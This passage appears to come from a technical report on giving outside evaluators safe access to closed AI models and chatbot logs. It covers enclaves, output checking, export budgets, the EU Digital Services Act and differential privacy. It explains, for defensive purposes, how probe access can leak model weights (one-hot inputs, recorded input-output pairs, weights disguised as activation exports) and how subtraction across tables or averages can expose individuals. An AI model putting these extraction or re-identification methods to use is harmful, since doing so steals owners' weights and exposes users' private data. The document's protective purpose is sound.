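Careless access to these signals can reveal the weights. Many steps in a model multiply a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce $y = Wx$. If the evaluator's code can set $x$ to a 1 followed by zeros, then $y$ is the first column of $W$. Moving the 1 to each position in turn reveals the whole matrix. Code that can only record $x$ and $y$ can recover $W$ almost as well, because 8,192 sufficiently varied pairs are enough to solve for a matrix with 8,192 columns.

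An interface can make this attack harder by offering signals only at points separated by more complicated calculations, as points in the residual stream mostly are. A strict limit on the size of the results that can leave would also keep nearly all the recovered weights inside, because the attack produces about one number for each weight.

The ICML paper also describes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently, meant to persuade more owners to take part. An owner would probably be most willing to allow the deepest access on its own premises, but the evaluator's questions and probe code would be safer with a neutral host.

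Some parts of these designs already work, while others exist only on paper.

| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclave with GPUs | Available commercially |
| Recording and steering | Working on open models, including inside an enclave |
| Expert routing and input gradients | Possible with general research tools such as NNsight, but beyond vllm-lens as released |
| Standard interface | A design that still needs building and testing |
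| Controlled exit | Pour Demain has demonstrated an access-control layer |
| The whole system on a closed model | No published trial |

The ICML paper calls the enclave technology "production-ready". That is fair if it means evaluators can rent the hardware and run large models on it, but a dishonest host can still use the physical attacks of autumn 2025 to break the enclave's security.

The strongest practical evidence comes from Pour Demain's trial, which ran vllm-lens in an enclave on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The work took roughly a third longer than without the enclave's protection. The trial shows that the tool and the hardware work together on a model of realistic size. It doesn't show that the controls would stop a determined thief, because the weights were already public and McCann-Sayles and Verma describe no attempt to break the controls.

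A trial with a closed model would answer more of the open questions. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced a November event in Brussels that would include a proposal for a European pilot, but named no company willing to provide a model. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September.

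### What the model's shape gives away

A system can protect a model's weights and still reveal its architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and the way they connect. With NNsight, the researcher's computer downloads a "meta" version of the model, which is the full structure without the weights, before sending an experiment. The researcher needs this structure to specify which part of the model to read or change.

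An owner may consider that structure a trade secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. Anyone who knows the number of layers $L$ and their width $d$ can estimate the size, since a standard model has about $12Ld^2$ weights, not counting its vocabulary tables. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion. A competitor could then estimate how much the model costs to run.

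Owners could hide some of these details without preventing the research.

| What the researcher might see | What it reveals | A way to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer numbers | The number of layers | Let the researcher ask for a position such as "halfway through" |
| An activation vector or a finished probe | The width | Keep both inside and release only the probe's error rates |
| The router's choices | The number of experts | Release only how far two sets of questions use the same experts |
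| Error messages and running times | The sizes of internal tables, or clues to them | Return a general error and release results at fixed times |

These measures make experiments harder to debug. NNsight can catch many mistakes on the researcher's own computer by checking whether the sizes of the tables match, but this check requires the model's real structure. The owner could instead supply a mock model with a different number of layers and a different width. Code that adapts to the mock would probably adapt to the real model too, though the first real run might still fail with an unhelpful error message.

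For double-blind tests, Trask and colleagues propose blacking out parts of the inference code, which only partly conceals the architecture. Someone reading the code can't see it, but a probe must still connect to a particular layer, and the probe's code can measure the vector it receives. They list deferred execution that masks the architecture as part of their next milestone, so they haven't solved this problem yet.

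How much of the model's structure to hide depends on the study. The institute can train its probe without knowing how many layers the model has. But a researcher who wants to work out which components combine to produce a refusal needs a map of those components, and hiding it would largely defeat the purpose of the study. Hiding the structure may also protect less than the owner expects, because outsiders have already inferred the width of a commercial model from its word probabilities. For detailed work, the owner could show the structure to a few named researchers under a confidentiality agreement and use the technical protection only for the weights.

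## Checking results before they leave

An enclave or supervised server protects secrets while a program runs, but the program's results can still reveal them. Researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's design from the detailed word probabilities its interface returned. A table of statistics can also expose one person's medical history, so research services that handle health records check results before releasing them.

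In 2024 UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, made its secure platform the normal way to use its data and forbade researchers to download participants' records. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody screened those files. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned that records were for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank (2026) found three such listings, one of which offered data on all 500,000 participants.

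The records did not include names, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought them. It concluded that people had altered the data and exported it from the platform. The institutions involved said that in two of the three cases, an unregistered person had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank could not independently verify this. It closed the platform on 23 April.

### How two safe tables can expose one person

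The simplest protection is a minimum group size. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS patient records, removes any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients. UK LLC, which links health records to long-running population studies, rejects any count below 10, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. It also rejects zeros, because a zero can reveal something about everyone in a group. For example, a survey finding that no man aged 45 to 49 in a village uses condoms reveals this about each of them.

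Hiding a small number doesn't help if readers can work it out. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* gives the example of a table that hides how many people in the youngest age group have heart disease. The table shows 10, 15 and 25 for the other groups and a total of 51, so the hidden number must be 1. The researcher therefore has to recalculate the total without the hidden group.

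Two tables can together cause the same problem even when every number in them is large enough to publish. Suppose an evaluator uses a chatbot's logs to count the users in one town who asked about depression. One table covers everyone aged 21 to 30, and another covers only the men in that age group. For simplicity, assume the logs record every user as a man or a woman.

| Users aged 21 to 30 | Asked about depression | All users |
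|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 24 | 40 |
| Men | 23 | 39 |
| Women, by subtraction | 1 | 1 |

The town has only one female user in this age group, and she asked about depression. Anyone who knows her and knows that she uses the chatbot has learned something private.

Rounding to the nearest 5 hides her, because both rows become 25 out of 40. Rounding also helps when the counts fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the true counts were 23 and 22, the tables would show 25 and 20, and a reader could tell only that the difference was between one and nine.

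The researcher has to round the counts before calculating anything from them. If the first row showed 25 out of 40 with a percentage of 60.0%, a reader could work out that the true figures were 24 and 40, because no other pair fits. OpenSAFELY's checkers often find this mistake.

The threshold also has to be chosen to fit the rounding. When OpenSAFELY removed counts of five or fewer, a published 5 could only have been a 6 or 7 before rounding. It now removes counts up to seven, so the smallest number a researcher can publish is 10, which could have been anything from 8 to 12.

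OpenSAFELY first recommended rounding counts only where it saw a particular risk. *Updated output checking processes* explains that such risks became harder to identify as more projects studied overlapping groups of patients, so OpenSAFELY now recommends rounding all counts. An AI company that let several evaluators study the same logs would face the same problem, since different evaluators might publish tables that reveal more together than separately. Differential privacy handles repeated releases more formally, by adding a measured amount of noise.

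### What the checkers do

Researchers on OpenSAFELY first apply these rules themselves and explain what each file shows. Two trained checkers then review the files independently. They can approve a file, ask for changes or reject it, according to OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*.

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs the OpenSAFELY output checking service, which received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the institute answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. Half the requests contained five files or fewer. Reviewers timed 75 reviews and finished about 95% of them in under 30 minutes, though the few longer ones took up a large share of their time.

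These times run from a request to the first reply, so a file that needs changes takes longer to release. The service now aims to reply within five working days. The Bennett Institute reports the same turnaround for the Secure Research Service at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The ONS lists 868 current projects there and checks all their outputs. It has moved to a single level of clearance to speed up releases, as ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes.

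OpenSAFELY publishes the main reasons for rejecting files.

| Problem | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation | 25% |
| Small counts not removed | 20% |
| Underlying data missing | 10% |
| Unsupported file type | 10% |

Clear presentation matters almost as much as correct rounding. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) warns that staff will reject a file they can't easily understand, even if it follows the privacy rules.

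The rejection figures cover only the mistakes that checkers caught. To estimate how many they missed, someone would have to recheck a sample of released files. Chien (2024) writes in *ABS DataLab output checking tools* that manual review at Australia's statistics bureau is not cost-effective and can introduce errors.

Manual checking is also hard to scale. UK Biobank says nearly 5,000 researchers use its platform each month and that checking their files by hand would take about 80 full-time staff. Its chief executive therefore planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, at first without any downloads of results (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automatic one by early 2027. Some users were still waiting for access in mid-September. The reopening was under way by December, according to a University of Manchester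 notice for researchers, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*.

### Applying the rules to AI models

The health services' rules apply almost directly to statistics from a chatbot's logs. The main change is to count users rather than conversations, because 50 conversations about a rare disease might all come from one patient.

Subtraction can also reveal a model's internal signals. Suppose an owner releases only average activations, so that the evaluator never sees the vector for a single prompt. The evaluator asks for the average over 300 prompts, then for the average over the first 299. If $\bar h_n$ is the average over the first $n$ prompts, the vector for the last prompt is

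$$h_{300} = 300\,\bar h_{300} - 299\,\bar h_{299}.$$

A minimum group size would allow both requests. To prevent this, the owner could fix the set of prompts before the study starts, or round the averages heavily.

Trained models are much harder to check than tables. OpenSAFELY's *Policies for Researchers* bars neural networks and language models unless a project has special permission, partly because there is no recognised way to assess whether some kinds of model reveal their training data. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or trains a classifier on user logs should therefore expect to leave the trained model in the protected environment and take away only its test results.

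Raw activations are a problem mainly because there are so many of them. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces 655,360 numbers for each token, counting one vector per layer. At two bytes per number, that comes to

$$8{,}192 \times 80 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ megabytes}.$$

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes in the same format. The activations for about 107,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would take up as much space.

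If an owner let researchers export that many activations, it would have to allow files large enough to hold the whole model. A dishonest researcher could put the weights in a file labelled "activations", and a checker looking at billions of raw numbers would probably not notice. A very large export is therefore a useful warning sign.

Genuine activations for 107,000 tokens take up as much space as the model, but they are not a copy of it, and nobody could simply load them and run the model. They depend on the text as well as the weights, and neighbouring layers repeat much of the same information. A smaller export isn't automatically safe, however. If the evaluator can record the inputs and outputs of a single weight matrix, a few hundred megabytes may be enough to reconstruct it. A competitor could also use recorded activations to train an imitation without recovering any weights.

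This is why designs for studying closed models release probe scores or summary figures. In the chemistry institute's probe experiment, only three counts left the enclave. A single score out of 300 can carry about 8 bits, and the three counts together can carry at most about 23.5 bits, which is less than three bytes, or about one and a half model weights. Even a thousand such runs would reveal only a tiny fraction of the model. But three bytes are enough to reveal the number of layers or whether a particular user has an illness, so someone still has to consider what the counts mean.

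### Human review, automatic rules and export budgets

An owner can have people read the results, have software apply fixed rules, or set an export budget, which limits how much data can leave, regardless of its content.

| Method | Speed | Likely errors | Power to block an embarrassing finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Usually days, including the wait | Checkers miss well-hidden leaks and may judge similar files differently | High if the owner employs the checkers |
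| Automatic rules | Probably seconds or minutes | Software misses leaks that its rules don't cover and rejects some harmless files | Low if both sides fix the rules in advance |
| Export budget | Almost immediate | Small secrets get through, while large but harmless files don't | Very low if both sides fix the limit in advance |

**Human review** works best for results that need judgement, such as sample answers from a model, and is wasteful for results that carry little risk. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a British course, teaches researchers to sort their statistics into types that need little review and types that need a lot. For example, checkers look at tables of counts for small groups and for figures that subtraction could reveal, but they can pass some other statistics without knowing the data. An AI company could sort results similarly, from single test scores, which need the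 least review, to raw transcripts, which need the most.

**Automatic rules** can handle far more files. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), a tender notice for a contract worth about £2 million, describes software that would rate each file red, amber or green. Red files would fail, green files would pass, and a score for the researcher's credibility would determine how humans review amber files.

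A researcher's good credibility score could help someone else who uses their account to take data. UK Biobank published the tender in February, two months before it learned that people had allegedly used registered researchers' accounts in this way. In an AI evaluation, the score could also put pressure on critics if the model's owner controlled it.

UK Biobank's Oversight Committee says that once output checks are in place, a repeat of the incident "should no longer be possible". That seems too confident, especially for the manual checks that come first. According to the February tender, human checking is costly and not failsafe.

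**Export budgets** protect large secrets better than small ones. If an owner limited all evaluators to a combined 100 megabytes a day, they could export one activation vector from one layer for each of about 6,000 prompts, which is enough for many probe experiments. Stealing 140 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take almost four years, or about one year if the thief compressed them to a quarter of their size. The limit has to be shared across accounts because ten accounts with separate limits could remove the weights ten times as fast.

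The same limit would do little to protect personal data. A file recording whether each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants has a particular disease needs only one bit per person, or about 63 kilobytes in total. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* initially promised a strict limit on file sizes and daily monitoring of exports. The Oversight Committee later rightly called for a check on what the files contain.

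None of these methods should let an owner suppress a result because it is embarrassing. On OpenSAFELY, the privacy check is separate from permission to publish, which NHS England grants. When authors ask for permission, they must point out anything that readers might find contentious. NHS England mainly checks that the work matches its approved purpose, and OpenSAFELY says NHS England has been "extremely supportive" so far. A company whose product launch depended on the result would have a much stronger reason to refuse permission.

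Some datasets on OpenSAFELY have terms that would suit an AI evaluation better. Researchers who use the ISARIC Covid-19 data must send its managers a copy of a paper at least seven days before submitting it, but do not need their approval. Researchers who use the ONS Covid-19 survey do need approval, which the ONS may not unreasonably withhold or delay.

The chemistry institute could go further by agreeing on the form of the result before the test. The contract might allow one whole number between 0 and 300, and software could release any result that fits. Nobody at the company would then need to see the score to approve it. If the institute also wanted to release sample answers, human checkers could review those separately, with a deadline and a short list of permitted reasons for refusal.

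### Secure environments under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines without depending on the companies' goodwill. The European Commission says the aim is to help researchers investigate systemic risks in the EU and assess what companies do about them. Article 40 would cover a chatbot's logs only if the service counted as one of these platforms or search engines, and it does not give researchers a general right to inspect AI models.

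National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators approve the researchers and decide how they get access. The regulator must consider personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service, according to *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, which may be a physical room or an online system. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists programming interfaces as another option. Companies must document the data, including its structure and any changes to it.

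Unlike in most AI evaluations, a regulator rather than the company decides whether the research needs a secure environment. But the company can still have too much control if its own staff check the results. Researchers should therefore ask who will review their outputs, how long the review will take and whether they can appeal.

It is too early to say how well these environments work, because there is little public evidence yet from studies completed inside them. The EU passed the law in 2022, but researchers could not apply for this kind of data until 29 October 2025, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Researchers’ access to platforms’ data* (2025). That December, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that "significant legal, technical, and organizational barriers" still hindered research. Regulators could help by publishing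 figures like OpenSAFELY's, including how many requests they receive, how long replies take and why checkers reject results.

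## Releasing datasets and user logs with differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person, whatever else a reader knows. Anyone who checks results before release therefore doesn't have to guess what other information readers might combine them with. This makes differential privacy useful when an AI company wants to publish statistics from its chat logs or let many researchers study the same logs.

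### Why removing names isn't enough

Conversations in a chat log can still identify people after a company deletes names, email addresses and account numbers. Suppose a user says she is the only vet on a small island and asks how to hide her drinking from her staff. Anyone who knows the island would recognize her, but software that searches for names would find nothing to delete. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models could help re-identify people on a large scale.

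Publishing statistics instead of text is safer, but exact statistics can also expose someone, as when two tables differ by a single user.

### What the guarantee says

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them also contains a particular person's data. Let $M$ be a procedure that turns a dataset into published results, with some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

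$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small extra probability $\delta$.

Epsilon also limits how much a reader can learn from the published results. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the vet's data is in the log. If $\delta$ is zero, epsilon limits how far the results can raise that estimate.

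| Epsilon | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest the 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But at an epsilon of 10 the mathematics promises almost nothing.

Delta should be far smaller than one divided by the number of users. A procedure that published each user's full record with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, but in a log of a million users it would expose one person on average.

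Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about groups. If a release shows that most users in a town are worried about a factory closing, readers learn something about everyone who lives there, including people who have never used the chatbot.

### Working out the noise

Suppose a company wants to publish how many users discussed each topic, with an epsilon of 1. It first works out the sensitivity, $\Delta$, which is the most that one user can change all the counts added together. The Laplace mechanism then adds a random number $x$ to each count, drawn from the distribution

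$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

This works because moving the counts by a total of $\Delta$ changes the probability of any set of published numbers by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$.

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$, which is about 1.4 if each user can appear in only one topic ($\Delta = 1$) and about 28 if each user can appear in twenty. The table shows the range that would contain the published count 95% of the time.

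| True number of users | One topic per user | Up to twenty topics per user |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37 to 43 | −20 to 100 |
| 4,000 | 3,997 to 4,003 | 3,940 to 4,060 |

The noise is the same size for every topic. With twenty topics per user, it is about as large as the count for the topic with 40 users, but it changes the count for the topic with 4,000 by only about 1%.

The Gaussian mechanism uses noise from a normal distribution instead. A standard formula for its standard deviation, valid for an epsilon of up to about 1, is

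$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta_2\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes one user can make. For twenty topics, that is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. With a delta of one in a million, the standard deviation is about 24, slightly better than the Laplace mechanism's 28. Gaussian noise is worse for one topic per user (5.3 against 1.4) and much better for a hundred (53 against 141).

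Both calculations assume that the company fixed its list of topics in advance. If software creates the topics from the conversations, a topic's name alone could identify the vet. The usual remedy is to publish a topic only if its noisy count passes a threshold. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula to set this threshold. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the threshold is 14 if each user can appear in one topic and 263 if each can appear in twenty. The company would always publish a topic with 40 users in the first case and almost never in the second.

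### How budgets add up

If a company answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, a researcher could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, which would reveal the exact count. Every release therefore uses up part of a privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, and so do the deltas:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_k.$$

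Twelve monthly releases, each with an epsilon of 1, add up to an epsilon of 12 for someone who uses the chatbot all year. To keep the year's total at 1, the company would have to use an epsilon of one-twelfth each month, which raises the standard deviation of the Laplace noise from 1.4 to 17. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation would have to grow only about 3.5 times, the square root of 12.

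If the company splits its users into groups that don't overlap, it can use the same epsilon on each group without increasing the total, because each person is in only one group. Researchers can also calculate whatever they like from results that are already public without increasing the total.

### Protecting a message or a person

An epsilon means little unless the company says whether it applies to one message, one conversation or everything one person wrote. If a release has an epsilon of 0.04 per conversation, the total for someone who had 50 conversations could be up to 2, enough to raise the 10% estimate to 45%. Protecting a single message hides whether someone sent it, but may not hide that the same person asks about depression every night.

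Protecting each user requires a cap on how much they can contribute, because no fixed amount of noise could hide a user whose contribution had no limit. A lower cap needs less noise but distorts the results more. For example, suppose 9,000 users discuss two topics each and 1,000 heavy users discuss twenty each. Lowering the cap from twenty topics to five cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 28 to 7, but it discards 39% of the data, all from heavy users, so their favourite topics would look less popular than they are.

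The right cap depends on data that the analyst isn't allowed to see. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that chooses the cap automatically. The system estimates the 83rd percentile of users' contributions from a random part of the data, then calculates the published results from the rest. It adds noise to the percentile too, because an attacker could otherwise add enough fake users to make the cap depend on one real person.

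Companies often settle for applying differential privacy to a unit smaller than a person. Google's system protects each upload from a device, though Cheu and colleagues plan to let analysts protect everything a user does in a week. Urania, another Google system, protects single conversations, and Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem.

### Four ways to release a log

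| Method | What researchers receive | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy tables | Fixed statistics, such as users by topic and country | Following trends | Researchers can't ask new questions |
| Query service | Answers to their own questions until the budget runs out | Testing a planned hypothesis | Exploration uses up the budget |
| Synthetic text | Invented conversations that resemble the real ones | Writing code and seeing typical language | An invented conversation isn't evidence that a real one took place |
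| Cluster summaries | Descriptions of common topics and their approximate sizes | Finding out what people use a model for | Descriptions are vague and small topics disappear |

**Query services** need a reliable record of how much of the privacy budget researchers have used. PySyft enforced the budget when researchers studied LinkedIn's data, but they had to trust the company running it. Google's system requires less trust because it uses enclaves. Devices encrypt their data and attach rules that set the epsilon, the delta and the number of times anyone may use the data. A key management service in an enclave enforces these rules and records how much of the budget each analysis uses. If Google erased that record, it would also destroy the keys needed to decrypt the data.

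Cheu and colleagues used the system to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. A small language model read the transcripts inside the enclave, and only noisy totals left it. The system doesn't yet stop leaks through timing or memory use. It runs on AMD processors, so a dishonest host might also be able to use the physical attacks of 2025.

**Synthetic text** comes from a language model trained on the real conversations with a private training method. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights using gradients $g_i$, one for each conversation or user in a batch of size $B$. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, then adds Gaussian noise:

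$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

The limit prevents any one conversation from having a large effect on the model, and the noise hides the smaller effect that remains. Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, but the finished model can generate any number of conversations without using any more.

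Researchers can read these conversations in full, which makes them useful as mock data. The mock data for the LinkedIn project misled researchers because it was too regular. Text from a privately trained model should imitate real logs better, but it is not a reliable record of events, because a strange passage might come from a real pattern in the logs, from public text the model learned earlier, or from a mistake.

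### Clio and Urania

Anthropic took a less formal approach with Clio, a system that finds patterns in millions of conversations with its Claude models. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards small groups and describes the rest. A model also rates the privacy of the result from 1 to 5. Researchers have used Clio to study the economic tasks in more than four million conversations.

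Clio has no epsilon, and its designers said formal guarantees were hard to apply to such detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues object that Clio's protection depends on how well a language model follows instructions, which could change with the next model. A minimum group size can also fail, because an attacker can fill a group with fake users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies attacks on Clio, and *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that attackers can reconstruct private information from Clio's output.

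Urania (2025) was Google's attempt to do the same job with a formal guarantee. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and the software converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A private clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
3. The software adds noise to each group's size and drops small groups. For the rest, it picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list and adds noise to the keyword counts.
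4. A language model writes a description from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations.

The model receives no private details in the last step, so it can't repeat any. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with their own simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic had not released the original. The totals below include an epsilon of 1 for the group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

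| Setting | Total epsilon | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | None | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows some results to become 148 times as likely. The number of groups ranged from about 300 at the strictest setting to about 3,700 at the loosest. The clustering algorithm caused much of the loss, because with a small privacy budget it put many centres far from any conversations.

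The descriptions became vaguer too. For a question about whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave the description "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges still preferred Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time, but when they scored each description separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail more than the AI judges did.

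### Two later designs

CALLIOPE, by Cohen and colleagues, uses keywords instead of clustering to find topics. A language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the software keeps only those that pass a private threshold. The model uses the remaining keywords to propose topics, sorts the conversations into those topics and then divides each topic further. With a small privacy budget, fewer keywords pass the threshold, so the topics become broader instead of random. CALLIOPE recovered useful topics at small epsilons where Urania did badly.

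However, if no keywords survive, the model generates topics from its general knowledge, and the list could look convincing without containing anything from the logs. A researcher should ask how many keywords survived and look at the noisy size of each topic.

SHIP starts from the questions researchers want to answer. A language model sorts each conversation by the features needed to answer them, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggested. A differentially private algorithm then creates a table of invented rows that keeps the main relationships between the features. Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent the output of different systems and asked it factual questions about WildChat, a public set of conversations.

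| System | Correct at epsilon 1 | Correct at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6% | 7% |
| Fixed list of categories | 35% | 39% |
| Categories found in the data | 45% | 45% |
| SHIP | 63% | 59% |

Chen and colleagues designed SHIP for this kind of question, whereas Urania is for open-ended exploration. The correct answers also came from categories with the same three-level structure that SHIP uses, which may have helped it. SHIP did no better with a larger privacy budget, so noise was probably not its main limitation. It still lost unusual patterns, and when conversations moved through several topics, it missed the longer sequences even at an epsilon of 10.

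### What companies have published

Google used Urania for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2.1 million real Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. Urania sorted the conversations into about 800 groups. The researchers published overall statistics and some of the groups' titles, without looking at any images or prompts. The total epsilon was at most 0.04 per conversation, with a delta of zero.

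The researchers found that people made shop displays, floor plans and chemistry diagrams as well as viral pictures. They call these results "directional" because they couldn't read conversations to check whether the software had classified them correctly. The study also relied on what users typed, so Urania had little to analyze if someone uploaded two pictures and wrote "make this look like this".

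In February, OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals, which publishes statistics that anyone can download on how people use ChatGPT by topic, age and place (OpenAI, 2026). Software removes personal details from messages, and a language model classifies the messages. OpenAI then adds noise and withholds figures for small groups. In October, it extended the data to September 2026 (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

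Neither the launch report nor *Download data and methodology*, which OpenAI published in early 2026, gives an epsilon. The methodology describes hiding "any single individual (or small group)" and then protecting "any particular message", so it's unclear whether the noise protects a person or a single message.

Signals helps researchers track common uses, but it is poorly suited to studying misuse. The early methodology excludes banned accounts, deleted conversations and users who opted out of training. Each month's figures also come from only 100,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Data dictionary*. If one message in 10,000 were a request for help with a crime, the sample would contain about ten such requests before OpenAI split them by country or added noise.

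### The Facebook URLs dataset

In 2020, Facebook released a very large protected dataset on shared web links, which let outside researchers compare views and shares by month, country, age and gender. It covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, and contained over 10 trillion numbers, according to infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* (2020). Messing, whose team built the dataset, says in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (2020) that it included data on links that billions of users saw.

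Social Science One, an academic group that negotiated access, accepted differential privacy to satisfy Facebook's reading of privacy law. Its *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* called for laws requiring companies to share protected data with independent researchers.

The guarantee protected individual actions, such as one user's click on one link. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* says this also gives the users themselves some protection, though less for someone who took thousands of actions. Researchers could study groups but couldn't follow one person from link to link. According to Facebook (2020), they could publish without the company's approval, apart from a limited review for confidential or user data.

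The noise made ordinary statistics unreliable. Social Science One warned that it could make a relationship look weaker, stronger or even reversed. In the simplest case, a researcher uses noisy counts to predict something else, and the noise shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the true counts and $\sigma_n$ that of the noise. If they are equal, the effect looks half its real size. Researchers can correct this because they know how much noise Facebook added. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* provides free software for doing so.

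Correcting for noise doesn't restore links that Facebook left out. For example, a false story that spread mainly in private messages might never reach 100 public shares, so it wouldn't appear in the data. *Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) examined possible bias from both the noise and the missing links.

A more serious omission became public in September 2021, when the New York Times reported that the data left out about half of Facebook's US users. These users hadn't engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook published that August.

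Differential privacy couldn't have prevented the error, because it only limits what a release reveals. It didn't cause the error either, because random noise largely cancels out in large totals and can't explain a total that is half what it should be. Researchers who receive protected data should therefore compare its largest totals with figures from another source before starting their analysis.

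### Judging a claimed guarantee

NIST gives the example of a software seller who promises that nobody could identify a person in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps buyers assess such claims by arranging the relevant factors in a pyramid and describing common mistakes, or "privacy hazards". A small epsilon does not protect people's privacy if the raw data is easy to steal or the software adds the noise incorrectly.

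An evaluator can test a claim by asking for the following:

- **The total epsilon and delta**, covering every release from the same data. A company that reports a separate epsilon for each query or month may have a much larger total.
- **What the epsilon protects**, and over what period. An epsilon of 1 for everything a person wrote in a year is far stronger than 1 for each message.
- **A list of everything published.** An exact total or a topic chosen after staff read the conversations falls outside the guarantee.
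- **Who can see the raw data** before the company adds the noise.
- **The code and its tests.** Outsiders should be able to check the caps, the noise and the budget record.
- **The expected error** in each figure, so that readers can tell a real change from noise.

Sampling can also make an epsilon smaller. If each conversation has a probability $q$ of being in the sample, and the analysis of the sample has an epsilon of $\varepsilon_0$, the overall figure is

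$$\varepsilon = \ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)\right).$$

Using a random 1% sample of conversations lowers an epsilon of 1.6 to about 0.04, but the lower figure is valid only if nobody can find out which conversations were sampled. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used random sampling but report only the total privacy loss, not the sampling rate, so readers can't tell how much of the protection depends on keeping the sample secret.

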